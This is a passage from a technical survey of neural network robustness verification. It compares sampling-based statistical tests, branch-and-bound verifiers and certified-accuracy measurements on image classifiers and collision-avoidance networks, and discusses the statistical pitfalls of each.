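where a negative logarithm counts as zero. This is about 19 in the example. Each test gets an error probability of δ/n. The chance that at least one of them is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is n × δ/n = δ. This is true even if the tests are not independent. The division costs little, because N depends only on the logarithm of the error probability. In the example, each test needs about 64% more samples than it would with the whole of δ.

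### Why stopping at a good result invalidates the interval

The error rate of an ordinary confidence interval applies to a single look at the data. Suppose a tester wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that a violation rate is below 3%. The tester recalculates the Clopper–Pearson upper limit after every draw and stops as soon as it is below 3%. This can happen after 99 draws with no violations, 157 with one, 208 with two, and so on.

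Now suppose the true rate is exactly 3%, so the claim is false. The chance of 99 clean draws is 4.9%, which is within the 5% allowance. But the tester has a further 2.6% chance of continuing and stopping at draw 157, and a 1.8% chance of stopping at draw 208. By then the total chance of a false claim is 9.3%, although each interval on its own has an error rate below 5%. If the tester is willing to continue indefinitely, the chance of a false claim rises to 100%.

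A tester who plans several looks at the results can keep the total chance of error within 5% by dividing that allowance among the looks, as PROVERO does. With three looks, each is allowed 1.67%. Stopping at the first look then takes 135 draws without a failure instead of 99.

Another solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, with the stated probability, all of them contain the true rate. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one to replace PROVERO's search with a single test whose result can be checked after every draw. They developed it to check whether compilers, which translate a network into faster code, change the network's answers, but they also ran it on PROVERO's original robustness problem. The test returns "yes" only if the data support p ≤ θ, "no" only if they support p > θ + η, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

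PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as this test on four combinations of network and compiler. When Li and colleagues forced a version of their method to answer "yes" or "no" every time, as PROVERO does, PROVERO still needed about 2.3 times as many. On simulated data with known violation rates, their method returned no false "yes" in 5,000 runs with rates above θ + η. When the rate was near the threshold, it declined to answer in at least 88% of runs.

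### The evaluation on 38 networks

The PROVERO evaluation used 38 deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same input. Of these, 33 classify handwritten digits from MNIST and have up to about 90,000 hidden units. The other five are well-known classifiers of ImageNet photographs, with 15 to 50 million hidden units. The evaluation started with 100 images per network and kept those that the network classified correctly. It covered 11 sizes of perturbation region for each digit and four for each photograph. The tests ran on Tesla V100 graphics processors, with a limit of 600 seconds per digit and 2,000 seconds per photograph. PROVERO returned "yes" or "no" in more than 95% of the digit cases and more than 98% of the photograph cases.

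For comparison, they ran ERAN, a verifier that tries to prove that no input in the region changes the label. ERAN calculates a set that contains every output the network could produce for the region. If every output in the set gives the same label, the proof succeeds. But the set also includes outputs the network never produces, so a failed proof may mean only that the calculation was too coarse. ERAN ran out of time on all five ImageNet networks. On the digits, it was inconclusive for more than half the images once each pixel could change by more than 0.05. PROVERO finished all 35,431 digit cases within the time limit, and returned "yes" wherever ERAN had found a proof.

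These results show that PROVERO can handle networks that ERAN cannot, but the two tools give different guarantees. ERAN's proof rules out every violation in the region, whereas PROVERO's "yes" in this comparison allows up to 0.11% of the region to violate the property and has a small chance of being wrong.

On the digits, PROVERO took about 30 seconds and 80,000 samples per image, which its designers describe as 687 times fewer than plain estimation. The median was 83,121 samples, almost exactly the total that the published formulas give for a run that goes through every refuting interval and then the final test. The typical image therefore took the longest possible run. A shorter run could not have returned a "yes", because PROVERO only tests a proving interval if it is wider than η, and θ was no larger than η in all of the designers' settings.

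The final test would have needed about 19,000 samples if it had been run alone with the whole of δ. An exact binomial calculation shows that a tester can meet both of PROVERO's guarantees at these settings with 10,600 samples, returning "yes" if there are four or fewer violations. The halving search is efficient at rejecting networks that are far from robust, but for mostly robust ones it made the test use several times as many samples.

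PROVERO needed roughly 640,000 to 750,000 samples per image for the ImageNet networks, which took about half an hour. It also works on networks that add random noise to their calculations, which ERAN cannot analyze. One such network, PixelDP, calculates a perturbation size within which it is supposed to have no violations. PROVERO returned "yes" for regions five times that size, with θ and η both at 1%, so the violation rate there was probably no more than 2%.

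### Does a low violation rate deter an attacker?

Adversarial density is PROVERO's term for the violation rate within a perturbation region. Attackers search for violations, so the density matters for security only if a low value makes that search harder. At a density of 0.1%, even random sampling would find a violation in only about 1,000 tries on average. Real attacks are much faster because they use the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the output toward another category.

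PROVERO's designers accept that density differs from the distance to the nearest violation, but argue that it is still informative about attacks. They define an image's adversarial hardness as the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO returns "yes", with θ and η both set to 0.1%. They compare this with the smallest perturbation that two standard gradient attacks, PGD and C&W, need to change the label. The average correlation over the networks is 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

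A correlation like this shows that, within one network, the images that withstand more random noise also tend to withstand stronger attacks. This would help someone find a network's most fragile images without access to its internals. The correlation does not show how large an attack has to be to succeed. If attacks always succeeded at a fifth of the hardness, the correlation would be 1, and every region that PROVERO approved would contain a violation that an attacker could find. The measurements by Li and colleagues resemble this case, because the sizes that pass the sampling test are often several times those at which attacks succeed.

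This difference arises because an attack changes all the pixels in the combination that affects the output most, while the effects of random changes largely cancel out. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that a simple linear classifier with 2,500 inputs withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest successful attack, and that the ratio grows with the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between categories are not too curved.

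Each correlation compares images within a single network, so the correlations also do not establish that hardness can rank different networks, although the designers recommend it for that purpose. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by measuring 229 networks under both random noise and attacks. The table shows three networks with the same architecture that differ only in how the researchers trained them to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

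| Training | Average robust fraction, noise up to 0.03 | Average robust fraction, noise up to 0.12 | Images with a violation rate of at most 1%, noise up to 0.03 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 47.1% | 89.8% | 0% |
| With random noise | 99.1% | 70.5% | 94.9% | 0% |
| With PGD attacks | 99.6% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

(The noise figures cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.)

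With ordinary training, about 90% of the images would pass a 1% threshold, yet AutoAttack defeats the network on all of them. The second and third networks differ by half a percentage point under small noise and by 46 points under attack. Larger noise separates them better, which favors hardness, a measure of how much noise an image can take before violations become common. But larger noise also separates the first two networks, even though neither has any resistance to AutoAttack.

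Even within single networks, the correlation is less reliable than the averages suggest. The PROVERO evaluation used 25 images per network. For Inception-v3, one of the ImageNet networks, the correlation with PGD was 0.58, but with so few images the 95% interval is about 0.24 to 0.79. The five ImageNet networks averaged 0.72 for PGD and 0.65 for C&W, lower than the digit networks. Li and colleagues later compared sampling and attacks on 24 combinations of network and image collection, mostly with about 100 images each, and found an average correlation of about 0.55. For the ResNet networks on ImageNet it was between −0.07 and 0.20, whereas the PROVERO evaluation had found 0.79 with PGD for one network of the same type. The two teams used different attacks, so this is not a strict replication, but it does mean that nobody should assume a strong correlation for a new network without checking.

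The hardness figure is also less certain than PROVERO's stated 99% confidence suggests. The search for the largest passing size runs the test at many sizes, each with a 1% chance of error. Li and colleagues calculate that their searches, which follow PROVERO's procedure and try up to 22 to 32 sizes, have an overall confidence of only 68% to 78%. Dividing δ among the sizes restores 99% confidence but requires about 1.5 times as many samples. The search also assumes that the violation rate rises with the perturbation size, which need not be true. For inputs on a single line, if the violations are exactly those between one and two units from the original, the rate is 50% within two units of it and 5% within 20.

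Density still distinguishes networks that a yes-or-no test cannot. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) also want to know how many perturbations succeed, not only whether one does. But they argue that when the region limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, violations can be too rare for random sampling to find. They therefore measure how widely an attack has to search from a random starting direction before it succeeds. How rare violations are depends on how much noise the tester adds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) measured error rates under random noise for CIFAR networks trained to withstand it, and found many errors around most of the test images.

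### One figure for a whole population of images

PROVERO's result applies to a single image. A buyer would also like to know how the network will behave on images that nobody has tested. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes measuring this with tower robustness, the probability that the network correctly classifies an image drawn at random from the population and then randomly perturbed. In effect, this is the network's accuracy on noisy images. The name comes from the tower law in probability, by which the overall average equals the average of the individual images' averages.

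Mu and Lim bound this figure in two stages. First, they run an exact binomial test on each image to decide whether its violation rate is at most κ, with an error probability of α. They then use the share of images that pass, S, to calculate the bounds:

lower bound = (1 − κ)(S − α) / (1 + α)

upper bound = 1 − κ + κS / (1 − α)

The lower bound assumes that images with violation rates of at most κ are correct only a fraction 1 − κ of the time, and that the others are always wrong. The upper bound assumes no violations in the first group and a violation rate of only κ in the second. The terms in α allow for mistakes in the individual tests.

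Mu and Lim applied this to six training methods, using 10,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the highest lower bound was just over 90.6%, for a method called CVaR, which trains the network on the worst of a set of random perturbations. Training on PGD attacks came second, with slightly more than 80%. The 90.6% must come from values of κ and α smaller than the default of 0.1 for each, because with the defaults the lower bound would be 0.9 × 0.9/1.1, or 73.6%, even if every image passed. Mu and Lim also tried smaller values, which generally raise the bound.

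A simpler method would give a more precise answer. Since tower robustness is a single probability, a tester can draw one random perturbation for each of the 10,000 images and count the correct classifications. If 90% are correct, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.6 percentage points. The two-stage method at its default settings could only place a perfect network between 73.6% and 100%. Its lower bound is also an estimate rather than a proven bound, because S comes from a sample of images.

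An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A tower robustness of 90% could mean that every image fails for a tenth of its perturbations, or that a tenth of the images always fail. Tower robustness also has the same weakness against attackers as PROVERO's result. Zhang and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 network with CVaR, the method with the highest lower bound here, and its accuracy under the C&W attack was zero.

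Tower robustness has the advantage that testers can combine it with proofs. An image whose whole perturbation region is proven safe contributes 100% to the average, so the share of images with such proofs is a lower bound on tower robustness. Sampling can then cover the remaining images. Mu and Lim tried this combination on a network trained to make proofs easier, but the network's lower bound was still among the lowest of the six.

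## Proven bounds from splitting the input region

Sampling leaves some chance of error, but the bounds on the robust fraction R from the first section are proven. A verifier gets them by settling whole groups of inputs at once. Branch and bound keeps splitting the pieces of the input region that it could not settle, so the bounds move closer together as the computation continues.

### Quartering a square

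Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each uniform between 0 and 1, and violates the property when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. The violating inputs form a triangle in the top right corner of the unit square that covers 12.5% of its area, so R is 87.5%. The verifier is not given R, but it can calculate the lowest and highest values of x1 + x2 over any smaller square.

The verifier first cuts the unit square into quarters. In three of them the sum never exceeds 1.5, so they satisfy the property. In the top right quarter the sum runs from 1 to 2, so that quarter is undecided. R is therefore between 75% and 100%. The verifier then cuts the undecided quarter into four smaller squares. One satisfies the property, the one in the top right violates it, and two are undecided. The verifier keeps splitting undecided squares in the same way.

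| Round | Squares checked so far | Still undecided | Lower bound on R | Upper bound on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 81.25% | 93.75% |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 84.375% | 90.625% |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 85.94% | 89.06% |
| 8 | 512 | 128 | 87.40% | 87.60% |

A random sample of 1,000 inputs would estimate R to within about ±2 percentage points at 95% confidence. By round 4, the verifier bounds R more tightly with only 32 checks and no chance of error. By round 8, its interval is ±0.1 points, which would require more than 400,000 random samples to match.

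This advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. Halving every side of a piece produces four pieces when there are two inputs, 1,024 when there are 10, and about a million when there are 20. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving the range of each pixel once would produce about 10^236 pieces.

The undecided pieces lie along the boundary between satisfying and violating inputs. To halve the unresolved share, the verifier has to cover this boundary with pieces half as wide. With d inputs, that takes about 2^(d−1) times as many pieces, which is twice as many for two inputs, 16 times as many for five, and over 500,000 times as many for 20. A sampler needs four times as many draws to halve its margin, however many inputs there are. The two methods improve at about the same rate with three inputs, and sampling improves faster with more than three. The 1,000 draws give a margin of at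 most about ±3 points, even when the input is a photograph.

This calculation assumes that the boundary depends on every input. If only two of 20 inputs affect the result, a verifier that splits only those two does no more work than it would on the square. Much of the research on branch and bound is about choosing what to split.

### Bounding a network's output

In the square, the verifier could calculate the range of x1 + x2 exactly. For a network, it has to use a range that is certain to contain every output for the piece but may be wider than the true range.

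The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. It ignores that different units depend on the same inputs. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always zero.

Linear bounds keep track of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum z entering a unit is between −5 and 7, the unit's output is at least 0 and at most 7(z + 5)/12. Substituting such lines through all the layers gives two linear functions of the inputs that bound the network's output from below and above. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through an example network with four hidden units and a true output range of −33 to 18.9. Interval arithmetic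 gives −56 to 32, and CROWN, a widely used linear-bound method, gives −42 to 24.3. Both methods become more accurate on smaller pieces, because more units then stay on one side of zero, where a ReLU is exactly linear.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) combines CROWN with input splitting in an algorithm called PV. PV works on the most probable undecided boxes first, since settling those would narrow the interval most. It chooses which input to split by quickly estimating how much each split would improve the output bounds. It then adds up the probabilities of the settled boxes. The inputs need not be uniformly distributed, as long as there is a formula for the probability of a box.

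The table shows PV's bounds on the violation rates of three ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs, for a standard safety property. The exact rates come from the earlier counting work by Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
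| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

After an hour on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the intervals were 0.2 to 0.6 points wide. The exact counts took several times as long on more powerful hardware. If an aviation authority required a violation rate below 3%, PV would have proved in ten seconds that N4,3 complies.

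Sampling would still be far quicker for anyone who does not need a proof. About 5,500 random inputs would give a 95% interval for N4,3 as narrow as PV's after an hour. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran a million samples on an ACAS Xu network in 0.6 seconds. The hour of computation therefore pays for certainty, since a sampler can get a narrower interval almost immediately. (The certainty also assumes exact arithmetic, because PV does not account for rounding errors.)

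Boetius and colleagues also measured how adding inputs affects PV's running time. They trained small networks on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using between one and eight facts about the person. PV had to determine whether the networks favored one sex by comparing how often each sex received a positive prediction. The number of possible people rises from 38,000 with four inputs to 2.4 billion with eight. PV finished within half an hour for up to seven inputs but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight. For up to three inputs, running the network on every possible person was faster.

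Network size, by contrast, had little effect on running time. With four inputs, PV took about as long for a network with 10,000 hidden units as for much smaller ones. Boetius and colleagues had not expected this, and they caution that the larger networks were no better at the task and may have had boundaries as simple as those of the smaller ones.

### Splitting on units instead of inputs

Images have too many inputs for this approach, but a small perturbation region usually leaves many of a network's units on one side of zero. BaB-prob, the 2025 method by Wang and Tsiotras, therefore splits on the units that could still be on either side. Each split creates one branch where the sum entering the unit is negative and another where it is zero or more. The unit's ReLU is linear within each branch, so the bounds on the rest of the network usually become tighter.

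A network with one input shows how the probabilities add up. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let a single hidden unit output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 0.5 minus the unit's output, and the property is that the network's output is above zero. The property holds when x is below 0.5, so R is 75%.

Before any split, the unit's output is between 0 and (x + 1)/2, so the network's output is between −x/2 and 0.5. The lower bound, −x/2, is above zero when x is negative, which has a probability of 50%, and the upper bound, 0.5, is always above zero. R is therefore between 50% and 100%.

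BaB-prob then splits on the sign of x:

- If x is negative, the unit outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.5. The whole branch satisfies the property and contributes 50%.
- If x is zero or more, the network outputs 0.5 − x, which is above zero until x reaches 0.5. This branch contributes 25%.

The sum is 75%, so a single split has given the exact answer.

In a larger network, each branch has its own lower and upper bound on the probability that an input belongs to it and satisfies the property. BaB-prob adds the lower bounds to get a lower bound on R, and adds the upper bounds to get an upper bound. It then splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds. It stops when the lower bound on R reaches the required threshold or the upper bound falls below it. A network has finitely many units, so the process must end, although the number of branches can double with every unit.

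The two versions of BaB-prob differ in how they choose the next unit to split. The first works through the layers in order, so when it reaches a unit, the earlier layers are already linear within the branch and the condition for the split is exact. The second estimates which split would improve the output bound most, and rejects units for which the condition is still too imprecise. The first did better on most fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The second did better on most convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image and can have tens of thousands of units in a layer.

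Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks satisfied a property with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise, allowing two minutes per problem. The table shows the share of problems each method decided. PROVEN, an earlier method, uses linear bounds without splitting.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | Better version of BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
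| Control tasks | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

PV's input splitting works best on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but it doesn't help on the digit problems, all of which BaB-prob decides, in an average of 1.8 seconds. BaB-prob has more trouble with large networks. In a separate test on digits, it decided every problem for networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, but only 57% for networks with ten layers of 1,024 units.

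BaB-prob stops as soon as it can determine whether R is at least 95%, so these results do not include interval widths. If it proves that R is at least 95%, R could be 95% or 99.9%.

The published results are also not fully certain, even though the algorithm can in principle produce proven bounds. Splitting on inputs produces boxes, whose probabilities are easy to calculate, but splitting on units cuts the region along slanted planes into shapes whose probabilities are hard to calculate when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. They calculate that their answers hold with more than 99.99% confidence in over 99.5% of the problems decided.

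This removes the main advantage over plain sampling. If R is near 95%, running the network on 100,000 random inputs would estimate it to within about 0.3 percentage points at 99.99% confidence, which is enough to answer the same question unless R is very close to the threshold. Wang and Tsiotras used the sampling toolbox SAVER to supply the correct answers when they checked BaB-prob on small networks. BaB-prob would need to calculate the branch probabilities exactly, or put proven bounds on them, to offer something that sampling cannot.

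### Measuring the inputs that are sure to pass

PV and BaB-prob report a probability. A related approach describes the set of inputs that satisfy the property and then measures its size. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps to those outputs. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, build a set guaranteed to lie inside the preimage.

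They define a quantitative property by an input set I, an output set O and a proportion p. The property holds if at least a proportion p of the inputs in I produce outputs in O. In their parking example, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units assigns each position on a grid to one of four parking lots. The input set I is the square occupied by the first lot, O is the set of outputs that rank the first lot highest, and p is 95%.

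The algorithm begins with a linear lower bound for each condition that defines O. Here, the conditions are that the first lot scores at least as high as each of the other three. Every input for which all the lower bounds are zero or more must pass, and these inputs form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The algorithm adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to make the polytope as large as possible. It then splits the region on an input or a unit and builds a new polytope in each part. The polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes add up to a lower bound on the share of inputs that pass.

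For the parking network, two polytopes covered 95.2% of the input set after 0.9 seconds, which proved the property. The second test used VCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots whether to climb or descend. In this test, the pilot's aircraft is above the other one and climbing while the other descends, so the correct advice is "clear of conflict". The relative altitude, the pilot's climb rate and the time until the aircraft meet all vary. For a network with 21 hidden units, the algorithm took 5.6 seconds to find six polytopes covering 90.8% of these situations, above the 90% target.

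The remaining 9.2% is unresolved. The algorithm builds only the set of inputs that pass, and it stopped once it reached its target, so R could be anywhere between 90.8% and 100%. This range is enough for a buyer who has a fixed minimum requirement, but not for one who must choose between two networks that both meet it.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to larger networks, including a controller with eight inputs and 128 hidden units that lands a simulated spacecraft. For these networks, they report coverage, the share of the true preimage that the polytopes fill. As they widened the permitted range of one velocity from 0.5 to 2 units, the number of polytopes needed for 75% coverage rose from 38 to 159 and the time rose from 34 to 135 seconds.

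For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 units, the algorithm split on units. It reached 75% coverage in about two minutes when each pixel could change by up to 0.07 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and in about five minutes at 0.08. At 0.09 it had reached only 16.5% after more than eight minutes.

Every image inside the polytopes is certain to pass, but the share of the region they fill is estimated by sampling, because calculating a polytope's exact volume takes a lot of computation. At a pixel change of 0.04, a leading yes-or-no verifier gave no answer, while two polytopes appeared to cover the whole region after three seconds. Because that coverage is estimated from samples, it does not prove full robustness.

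### Using samples to guide or tighten a proof

Samples do not weaken a proof if they only guide the search for it. The preimage algorithm uses sampled volumes to choose where to split next and to judge when it has probably reached the target. For the parking and aircraft properties, it computed the exact volume before counting the property as proven, so those two results are certain. In the hybrid methods below, samples replace part of the proof, so the final result holds only with a stated confidence.

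Mangal, Nori and Orso proposed an early version in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). They first use bounds on the network to find a region that contains every violation and some inputs that satisfy the property. They then concentrate their samples on this region to estimate what fraction of it violates the property. In the unit square, three rounds of quartering prove that 84.375% of the inputs are safe. Drawing 1,000 samples from the other 15.625% would estimate R to within about 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 2 points if they were drawn from the whole square. If the sampler also skipped the squares that the verifier has proved to violate the property, the margin would fall to 0.2 points.

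ε-ProVe, the method from *Enumerating Safe Regions*, splits the input region as PV does but judges each piece by sampling. It draws 3,500 random inputs from the piece and marks it safe if all of them satisfy the property, or unsafe if all of them violate it. If the results are mixed, it splits the piece. This amounts to applying the zero-failure bound from the first section to each piece. If more than 0.5% of a piece violated the property, the chance of 3,500 clean draws would be less than 0.995^3,500, or about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 pieces, the overall confidence remains above 99.9%.

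A "safe" piece can therefore contain up to 0.5% violations. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe marked 97.47% of the inputs as safe in 27 seconds, so R is at least 97.0% (0.9747 × 0.995) at 99.9% confidence. Plain sampling with a million draws estimated 99.25% in 0.6 seconds. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took a minute to mark 64.7% as safe, while plain sampling estimated 67.6%.

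Plain sampling is better if the user only wants to know R. ε-ProVe also shows where the safe inputs are. Marzari and colleagues suggest this could help developers retrain a network on its unsafe areas. On two other networks, ε-ProVe marked the whole region as safe, and a conventional verifier then proved that neither region contained a violation.

ε-ProVe is not always faster than a proof either. On network N4,3 in the table above, it took 65 seconds to report that the violation rate was at most 3.61%, at 99.9% confidence. PV had a certain upper bound of 2.92% after ten seconds. Across 36 ACAS Xu cases, PV gave a tighter upper bound in less time in 13.

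PT-LiRPA (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses samples earlier in the calculation, to estimate the range of values that can enter each unit of the network. The linear bounds depend on these ranges, which the usual methods overestimate. PT-LiRPA runs random inputs from the perturbation region through the network and uses the lowest and highest values observed at each unit. The narrower ranges can produce much tighter bounds on the output, but the true extremes may lie outside the observed ranges, and a violation could occur there.

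For one unit, 459 samples give 99% confidence that the observed range covers at least 99% of the region. For a 300-unit network to meet the same standard as a whole, the paper's formula requires about 309,000 samples per unit. A tester who only wants to know that 99% of inputs keep their label could get the same guarantee by running the complete network on 459 samples, provided none of them changes label.

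In PT-LiRPA, Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, to limit how far the true extremes can lie beyond the observed ones. This lets them make claims about every input in the region, at a stated confidence level. At 99% confidence or more, they report robustness for perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as conventional verifiers could prove. These results may help a developer judge a network when no verifier can prove whether it is robust, but they do not rule out a violation.

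## Robust accuracy on a test set of images

The bounds in the previous section each describe a single perturbation region. Robust accuracy, the most widely reported percentage in the field, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at every point in their perturbation regions. An image therefore counts as a failure whether its region contains one misclassified point or many.

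*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, lists several names that published results use for robust accuracy, including "astuteness", "adversarial accuracy" and "certified accuracy". The last two can mislead, because testers can rarely compute robust accuracy exactly. "Adversarial accuracy" often means the share of images that survived an attack, and "certified accuracy" the share that a verifier proved safe. For the same network, adversarial accuracy can be above 90% while certified accuracy is close to zero.

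### A ceiling from attacks and a floor from proofs

Suppose a tester has 100 images, and the network misclassifies 10 of them unperturbed. The tester attacks the other 90 and finds a violation for 15. That makes 25 failures, so robust accuracy on this set is at most 75%. A verifier then checks the remaining 75 images. It proves that 60 have no violation, so robust accuracy is at least 60%. It runs out of time on the other 15, which are the unresolved share.

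Bosman, Berger and colleagues point out in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that some studies leave out images that the network misclassifies from the start. The tester would then divide by 90 instead of 100, and the same test would give a range of 66.7% to 83.3%.

Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave that bound far too high. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained with CVaR had an accuracy of 41.8% under a PGD attack with ten steps, 33.5% with twenty steps, and zero under the C&W attack. A tester who had stopped after ten PGD steps would have reported an upper bound of 41.8% for a network whose robust accuracy is zero.

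The floor depends just as much on the verifier. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers on the same networks. They limited the Euclidean size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Three of their networks show how far the results can differ:

| Verifier | Digits, trained on attacks | Photographs, trained on attacks | Digits, trained to limit sensitivity |
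|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| β-CROWN (branch and bound) | 2.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| LipNaive | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| SDP-CROWN (2025) | 33% | 9% | 79.5% |
| New method with branch and bound | 96.5% | 49% | 82.5% |
| Ceiling from PGD attacks | 98.5% | 63.5% | 84% |

The first network's certified accuracy ranges from 0% to 96.5%, depending on the verifier. α-CROWN and β-CROWN do badly because they enclose the possible values in each layer in a box. A box suits a separate limit on each pixel, but a limit on the total change gives a ball. In 784 dimensions, the corners of a box around a ball are √784 = 28 times as far from the center as the ball's surface, so the verifier has to rule out violations at values the network can never reach. The new method tracks how the first layer stretches and tilts the ball.

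LipNaive multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can amplify a change. This works only if training has kept those factors small, but on the third network it certified 77% of the images at one second per image, while β-CROWN used its full 150 seconds and certified none. A low certified accuracy may therefore be due more to the choice of verifier than to the network.

### From the test images to other images

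The range of 60% to 75% in the example applies to those 100 images. If the tester drew them at random from a wider population, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of that population that the same verifier would certify is 49.7% to 69.7%, based on 60 successes in 100. True robust accuracy could be higher, because some unresolved images may be robust. The upper limit for robust accuracy therefore has to come from the 75 images on which the attack failed, which gives 83.1%. The tester can say, at 95% confidence, that robust accuracy in the population is between about 50% and 83%.

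More images would reduce only part of this uncertainty. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the range would be about 59% to 76%, and nearly all of that width would come from unresolved cases. A better verifier or attack would resolve those cases, but with only 100 images, a margin of about ten points on each side would remain.

Testers often use few images because complete verification is slow. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) speed it up with BaVerLy, a tool that groups images that activate the network's units in similar ways. It tries to prove the whole group robust at once, starting from an intermediate layer. If the proof fails, it removes the image most likely to have caused the failure and continues with the rest. This was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying images one by one, and in the best case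 it cut the time from 24 hours to six. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that proofs for the tested images guarantee nothing about other images.

Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation size the tester picks. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at one size even if one fails just beyond it and the other withstands much larger changes. Kielhöfer and colleagues instead fix the acceptable failure rate, for example 5% of correctly classified images, and report the largest perturbation size that the other 95% withstand. They needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks did better on this measure. About 100 were enough if they assumed that the largest size each image withstands follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Bosman and colleagues found support for that assumption in 11 of 12 digit classifiers, but not in most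 networks trained on attacks, so relying on it is risky for the networks that security-conscious buyers are most likely to consider.

### Running verifiers in sequence

A proof from one sound verifier is enough to show that an image is safe, even if other verifiers fail to prove it. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) therefore run a quick verifier on every image and pass only the images it can't prove safe to a slower verifier. The certified set contains every image that either verifier can prove safe, so it is at least as large as the set from either one alone.

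The quick verifier replaces each ReLU with linear constraints. The slow one uses semidefinite programming, which also constrains the products of the units' values and usually gives tighter bounds. It needs about 35 minutes for each of the nine wrong digits that an image could be mistaken for. These are the results for a digit classifier with 500 hidden units:

| Largest change per pixel | Quick verifier | Slow verifier | Cascade | Ceiling from PGD | Unresolved after cascade |
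|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% | 4 points |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% | 6 points |

At a perturbation size of 0.15, the lower and upper bounds are equal, so the robust accuracy on the test set is exactly 84%. At 0.25, the slow verifier alone leaves 20 percentage points unresolved, and the cascade reduces this to six. The cascade certifies 36% of the images, which is the sum of the two verifiers' individual shares, 14% and 22%. The two therefore certified entirely different images, which is odd if the slow verifier is more precise. Maleki and colleagues explain that the slow verifier's solver often fails to converge, so at this size the cascade mostly compensates for numerical failures.

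The cascade also saves time. At 0.10, 42% of the images never reach the slow verifier, and the average time per image falls from 329 minutes to 191. A version that also drops constraints that barely affect the bounds takes 111 minutes. That is still slow for one handwritten digit, but the cascade did not include the leading current verifiers, which could run first.

The percentages are all multiples of two, which is consistent with a test on 50 images. If the test did use 50, the 36% is 18 images, with a 95% interval from 23% to 51%, so the choice of images adds more uncertainty here than the unresolved share. Maleki and colleagues also report results for a second network, but these need checking. The slow verifier's certified accuracy and its running time, to a hundredth of a minute, are the same for both networks at all four sizes, which is very unlikely for networks with different parameters.

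### Networks trained to be easy to verify

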